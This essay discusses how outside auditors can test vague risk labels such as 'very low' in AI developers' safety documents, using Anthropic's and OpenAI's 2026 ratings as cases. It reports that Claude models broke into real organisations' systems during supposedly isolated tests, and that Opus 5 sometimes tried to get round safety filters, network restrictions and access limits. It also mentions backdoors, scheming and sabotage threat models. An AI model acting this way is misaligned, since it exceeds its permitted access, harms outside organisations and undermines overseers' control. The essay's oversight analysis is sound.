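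Skill at one level of probability also does not establish skill at a more extreme one, and even a long clean record at the extreme level can be weak evidence. Suppose a reviewer has rated 240 independent claims at 99.9% and never been wrong. She would have a 79% chance of such a record if her true rate were 99.9%, and a 30% chance if it were 99.5%. The record favours the higher rate by a ratio of only 2.6, although her error rate would be five times as high at the lower one.

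A bad record carries over to other kinds of claims more readily than a good one. A reviewer whose "strong" claims about 200-hour tests often prove false has given readers no reason to trust her claims about attacks that might come at any time over several years, where more is at stake and there are fewer chances to check. An executive can take the record and its limits into account if the safety case shows both beside the label, for example: "Strong (90–99%). Of 120 earlier claims with this label, 115 proved true. All of them were about tests lasting less than six months, and none was about a catastrophe."

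## Auditing the labels in AI developers' safety documents

AI developers already publish labels, often without a range or a record. In July 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 5 with a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The *System Card* (2026) rates the model's alignment risk as "very low". Alignment risk is the danger that a model will help cause a catastrophe by doing something its developer did not intend. The label describes the risk rather than the argument behind the rating, but readers can trust the label only as far as they trust that argument.

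### One label over a year

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first of these ratings, for the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes the full wording of the ratings for two later models in his posts *Claude Opus 4.8* and *Claude Opus 5*.

| Date | Models | Alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models of summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
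| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Low", later corrected to "very low" |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
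| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | All models up to 15 July | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview judges that the risk has risen but keeps the label "very low". The label therefore covers at least two levels of risk, and readers can't tell whether the second is a tenth higher than the first or five times higher.

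The first June entry was a mistake. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has more safeguards. The executive summary of their joint card originally gave the alignment risk as "low", and on 25 June Anthropic (2026) changed this to "very low" to match a later section of the card. Because neither label had a defined numerical range, the correction could have meant a hundredfold change in the stated risk or almost none.

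### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic also publishes a periodic Risk Report covering all its models. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the August edition raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. Rep. Casar's office noted in a letter to the company that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

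Mowshowitz goes through the August argument in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic divides the main part of the risk into three kinds of misalignment: kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that would show up across many situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular situations. For each one,

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

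Anthropic gives verbal estimates for these terms. For example, it considers unknown, widespread misalignment "very unlikely" and thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. It concludes that its claims support a rating of "very low", but chooses "low" because its uncertainty has increased.

The risk is "very low" if Anthropic's argument is sound. A decision-maker needs the "low" rating, which also accounts for the chance that the argument is unsound.

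Mowshowitz points out that the report's overall label had to be "low" anyway. A separate claim rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor that someone plants during training, as "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. Better evidence about the models' hidden abilities could restore "very low" if uncertainty accounts for the label, but not if the risk of a planted backdoor does.

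The change also affects Opus 5, whose card came out three weeks before the report. Anthropic had rated Opus 5 "very low" because it was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which had that rating, and showed no worse alignment. When the rating for the existing models rose to "low", the same reasoning gave "low" for Opus 5 too.

### What outside reviewers found

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed a different rating in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), that the risk of a catastrophe from AI systems automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that the report does not adequately support this rating, and criticises the rigour of the argument, which relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even a unanimous answer would be weak evidence, because the 16 share an employer and use the same tools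 in similar ways.

METR objects to the argument, so its objection doesn't show that the risk is high. An auditor should report separately on how well the argument is supported and how high the risk is, since a company could respond to this criticism by finding better evidence and keeping the same label.

METR also had access to unpublished material. It kept two versions of its review because Anthropic had revised the report. METR (2026) recommends the original version, which covers the report as METR first received it and so lets readers see what Anthropic had claimed before anyone criticised the report. But METR published its findings on 8 May, a month after Anthropic had rated the more powerful Mythos Preview. An outside review that takes three months may describe a model that is no longer the company's most capable.

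The August report had no such review when it appeared. A trust that helps to govern Anthropic can request one, but according to Mowshowitz it had not done so. His main objection concerns the list of eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic designed its defences with these eight in mind, so their success against the list is little evidence of how they would handle a ninth.

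### OpenAI's "cannot rule out"

In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. Less than four weeks later it decided that the model had. Someone could use the phrase whether they thought the chance was 2% or 90%, so it doesn't give a probability. The statement also could not have proved wrong, because even if Astra had turned out to be less capable, OpenAI would still have been right that it couldn't rule out the possibility in August.

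The phrase is more useful as part of a decision rule. If a company applies stronger protections whenever it can't rule out a dangerous ability, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to relax them. Anthropic follows this rule for known biological and chemical weapons. The company finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Opus 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training make these weapons, so it treats the model as if it could.

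The rule's strictness depends on what the company means by "ruling out". If it means a probability below 1%, protections will start much sooner than if it means below 20%. An auditor should ask for this threshold even if the company has no precise estimate of the probability for the model itself.

### What outside rules ask for

Developers can use the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic lists the code among the rules its compliance framework covers. Developers that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may express the estimate as a word such as "moderate", a position in a risk matrix or a numerical range. The label "very low", with no number attached, could therefore be an acceptable format.

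The code is stricter about how signatories then decide whether to accept a risk. They must set measurable criteria, leave a safety margin and explain why the risk is acceptable. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, so an auditor can ask what would turn "very low" into "low".

A label cannot show whether a risk meets one of the tests in British safety law. Feakins and colleagues explain that whoever is responsible for a risk must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A very low risk can fail this test if the company could reduce it further with little effort.

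#### Levels that grade something else

Several schemes use numbered levels that readers could mistake for safety ratings. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent auditing of AI companies, proposed four AI assurance levels in January 2026. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest involves continuous checks that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. The levels describe how thorough the audit is, not how good the safety argument is, so even an audit at the highest level might find that the argument is poor. A safety document should therefore state the audit's level and its findings separately.

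Developers also have their own levels, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. Feakins and colleagues compare these with safety integrity levels, but AI developers set theirs under voluntary commitments rather than an industry standard. Opus 5 has what Anthropic calls "ASL-3 protections", a set of safeguards rather than a measured reduction in risk.

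Feakins and colleagues suggest writing industry standards for individual hazards, as car-makers have done, though they acknowledge long-standing reservations about integrity levels. Common standards would at least make a level mean the same thing at every company.

### An audit of the Opus 5 rating

An auditor can test a published label by asking seven questions in order. The answers to the later questions mean little until the first two are settled.

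#### Is the label defined?

The Opus 5 card gives no probability for "very low" in its summary or its definition of the threat. But Anthropic defines other labels in the card exactly. In a test of whether models can design DNA that gets past gene-synthesis companies' screening, a model reaches "low concern" if it succeeds for all ten target pathogens with at least one screening method. Opus 5 succeeded for seven, so anyone with the results can confirm that it did not reach "low concern".

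The auditor should privately ask each of Anthropic's assessors what probability range they had in mind for a label. If one says "below 1%" and another says "below 0.01%", the company has no shared definition to publish.

#### What claim, harm and period does it cover?

Anthropic describes a system that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act on its own and conceal what it does. Such a system might "irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe". The harmful event is this increase in risk, not the catastrophe itself. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the system raises the probability of catastrophe by ten percentage points. That adds 0.1 percentage points to the overall probability of catastrophe, so a developer could honestly report the same danger as "1%" or "0.1%".

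The definition does not specify a time period, which matters for a company that releases models often. Anthropic issued four system cards between 28 May and 24 July. If each release added a separate risk of 0.1%, the four together would add about 0.4%.

The auditor should also check that similar words refer to the same claim. In the summary of the May card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) wrote that catastrophic risks from deploying the model "remain low", a label that covered several kinds of catastrophe. Someone who compared that label with "very low" in the July summary might think the risk had fallen.

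#### Who assigned it, and when?

The 2025 pilot report named four authors and two internal reviewers. The title page of the Opus 5 card gives only the company's name and the date, 24 July. Anthropic had begun to review its old test transcripts just one day earlier, so a label assigned on 24 July could hardly have reflected the review's findings.

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and Britain's AI Security Institute did some testing. The card also includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment. That review may catch errors, but it isn't independent, because Anthropic developed Claude and the assessment is of Claude's own alignment.

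*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a further check, on whether the person who approves a deployment understands its safety case. Barrett and colleagues worry that time pressure and AI-written documents could leave a company with a coherent safety case that nobody there properly understands. The decision-maker would sign a statement that her understanding is sufficient, list what she doesn't grasp, and show that she can explain, reason about, challenge and revise the case, and predict what follows from it. For Opus 5, an auditor might ask her to predict how the rating would change if a particular test turned out to be faulty. Barrett and colleagues have designed ways to test this understanding but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

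#### What evidence would change it?

The Opus 5 rating is a comparison with Fable 5, so it should change if the Fable 5 rating changes, or if Opus 5 proves more capable, less well aligned or better at hiding its actions than Fable 5. These conditions are implicit in the argument, so the auditor can write them down and ask Anthropic to confirm them.

The test results are harder to connect to the label. Monitoring of Opus 5 inside Anthropic found occasional attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses and seemed aimed at finishing the user's task. Anthropic could say whether a rate of 0.1% would have changed the label to "low". Answering before it tests the next model would commit it to a standard, whereas afterwards it could fit its answer to the result.

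#### Do independent raters agree?

The auditor should give the same evidence to several outside experts, with the label and the conclusion removed, and ask each one privately for a probability. An expert who knows that the company chose "very low" may use that as the starting point for their own estimate.

Suppose five experts answer 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%. The middle answer is 0.1%, which would just meet a threshold of 0.1%. The average is 0.53%, more than five times the threshold. If the company trusts the experts equally, it should use the average, which comes mostly from the 2% answer. Before reporting any figure, the auditor should therefore find out what the expert who gave that answer knows or suspects.

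#### Does the combining rule pass extreme cases?

Under the rule used for Opus 5, a model no riskier than the last one gets the same label. An auditor can test this rule by imagining a long series of models, each slightly riskier than the one before. If each comparison could miss a 25% increase in risk, the risk after four comparisons could be about 2.4 times the original with no change in the label. To prevent this, the company should regularly reassess the risk from scratch, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports.

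The August rule can also fail because it adds up separate risks. If "low" means 0.1–1%, three risks of 0.5% are each low, but their total of 1.5% is above that range. The auditor should also look for a claim that many others depend on. In the August report, this is the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

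#### Is there a record of earlier ratings and outcomes?

Anthropic's ratings go back to October 2025, and no catastrophe has followed. This is only weak evidence that the ratings are accurate, because even with a 5% annual risk, there would be a 95% chance of a year without a catastrophe. Some supporting claims have had clearer outcomes. For example, a claim in April that Anthropic would quickly notice a model attacking real websites during a test would have been wrong. When the company searched its old transcripts, it found 141,006 test runs in which a model had unintended access to the internet.

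These evaluations are indirect evidence about the Opus 5 monitoring, because the monitoring figures describe ordinary internal use. But the evaluations still count against any argument of the form "we have seen no sign of it, and we would have noticed".

The record should also include failures of safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports another disclosure from August, about an eleven-month gap in those filters. The auditor should enter it under the rating for biological weapons, since it doesn't bear on the one for alignment.

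### A model entry

The entry below shows how an auditor might rewrite the Opus 5 rating in October 2026. The evidence comes from the published documents, but the probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the year after its release, Claude Opus 5 will not take misaligned actions that raise the chance of a global catastrophe by one percentage point or more |
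| Label and range | Low (0.1–1% chance that the claim is false) |
| Estimate | About 0.25%: a risk of 0.05% if the argument is sound (90% likely) and 2% if it is not |
| Main evidence | No more capable overall than Fable 5; attempts to get round restrictions in under 0.01% of monitored responses; monitoring found no sandbagging or evasion of oversight |
| Main doubts | A model that could hide its intentions might produce the same results; Anthropic took three months to notice attacks by other models during tests; it ran most of the evaluations itself |
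| What would lower the label | Outside testers secretly train models to misbehave, and Anthropic's monitoring catches nearly all of them |
| What would raise it | One confirmed case of the model deliberately deceiving its monitors |
| Raters | Name and date for the company's rater; separate figures from outside raters who have not seen the label |
| Record | Alignment risk rated since October 2025; no resolved claims yet in this range |

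The estimate is 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 2%, or 0.245%. Four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. The rater would need to be at least 97.4% confident in the argument to bring the total below 0.1% and justify the label "very low". The experiment with secretly trained models might provide that confidence.

A reader who disagrees with this entry can identify the assumption they dispute, which they couldn't do with "very low". For example, someone who thinks the risk would be 10% if the argument failed will get about 1%, and can see that this assumption explains the difference.

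### Why a developer may prefer the vague label

The company that assigns the label also earns money from the model, and a label with no probability range is hard to prove wrong. The company can respond to an accident by saying that "very low" never meant impossible, and if no accident happens, the rating looks right whether the true risk was one in ten thousand or one in twenty.

Outsiders also lack the material they need to check developers' claims. Rep. Casar's office objected that Anthropic's assurances could not be tested while the company withheld its logs. Mowshowitz expects developers to change their thresholds, or work around them, when a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless. He wants companies to keep to the thresholds even then, because a rule made in advance is of little use if the company can rewrite it under pressure to release a model.

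Self-interest alone doesn't easily explain Anthropic's conduct in August. The company raised its own risk rating, disclosed embarrassing failures and decided not to release its most capable model, though Axios reported that it was not slowing development broadly. Mowshowitz thought moderately better of the company afterwards. But a system that depends on such candour gives an advantage to competitors that disclose less. The remedy is to ask every developer the same questions and have someone other than the developers choose which ratings to audit.

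### The case against demanding numbers

A company that needs a risk below 0.1% may simply report 0.09%. In the model entry, it could raise its confidence in the argument from 90% to 98% without running any new tests, and nobody could prove the 98% wrong. The estimate would then fall to 0.089% and qualify for the label "very low".

A demand for numbers can also lead people to use the wrong ones. Feakins and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo Research as reducing "the risk of scheming" from over 10% to under 1%. Those figures are measured rates of covert behaviour in a set of tests, not the probability that a deployed model will scheme, let alone cause a catastrophe.

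Fixed numerical limits may also leave out important evidence. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better on automated biology tests, but Anthropic judged it the weaker model for developing novel weapons, partly because of a 24-hour protein design exercise. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while one run of an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 and another delivered none. A rule based only on test scores would have ignored this. However, there were only three runs, and Mowshowitz objects that a competent user would have stepped in when the model got stuck. Using judgment let Anthropic consider relevant evidence, but it also gave the company room to reach a convenient conclusion.

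These objections are good reasons not to accept a number without its evidence, but weaker reasons to accept a word without a range, because a company can choose a convenient word as easily as a convenient number. An auditor can ask for a range that spans a factor of ten, which requires little precision, and allow "no estimate" as an answer. If the company gives no estimate, it should treat the claim as unproven, not as low risk, when it decides whether to deploy. The company can give exact probabilities for supporting claims that testers will settle within months, since an invented figure would soon damage the rater's record.
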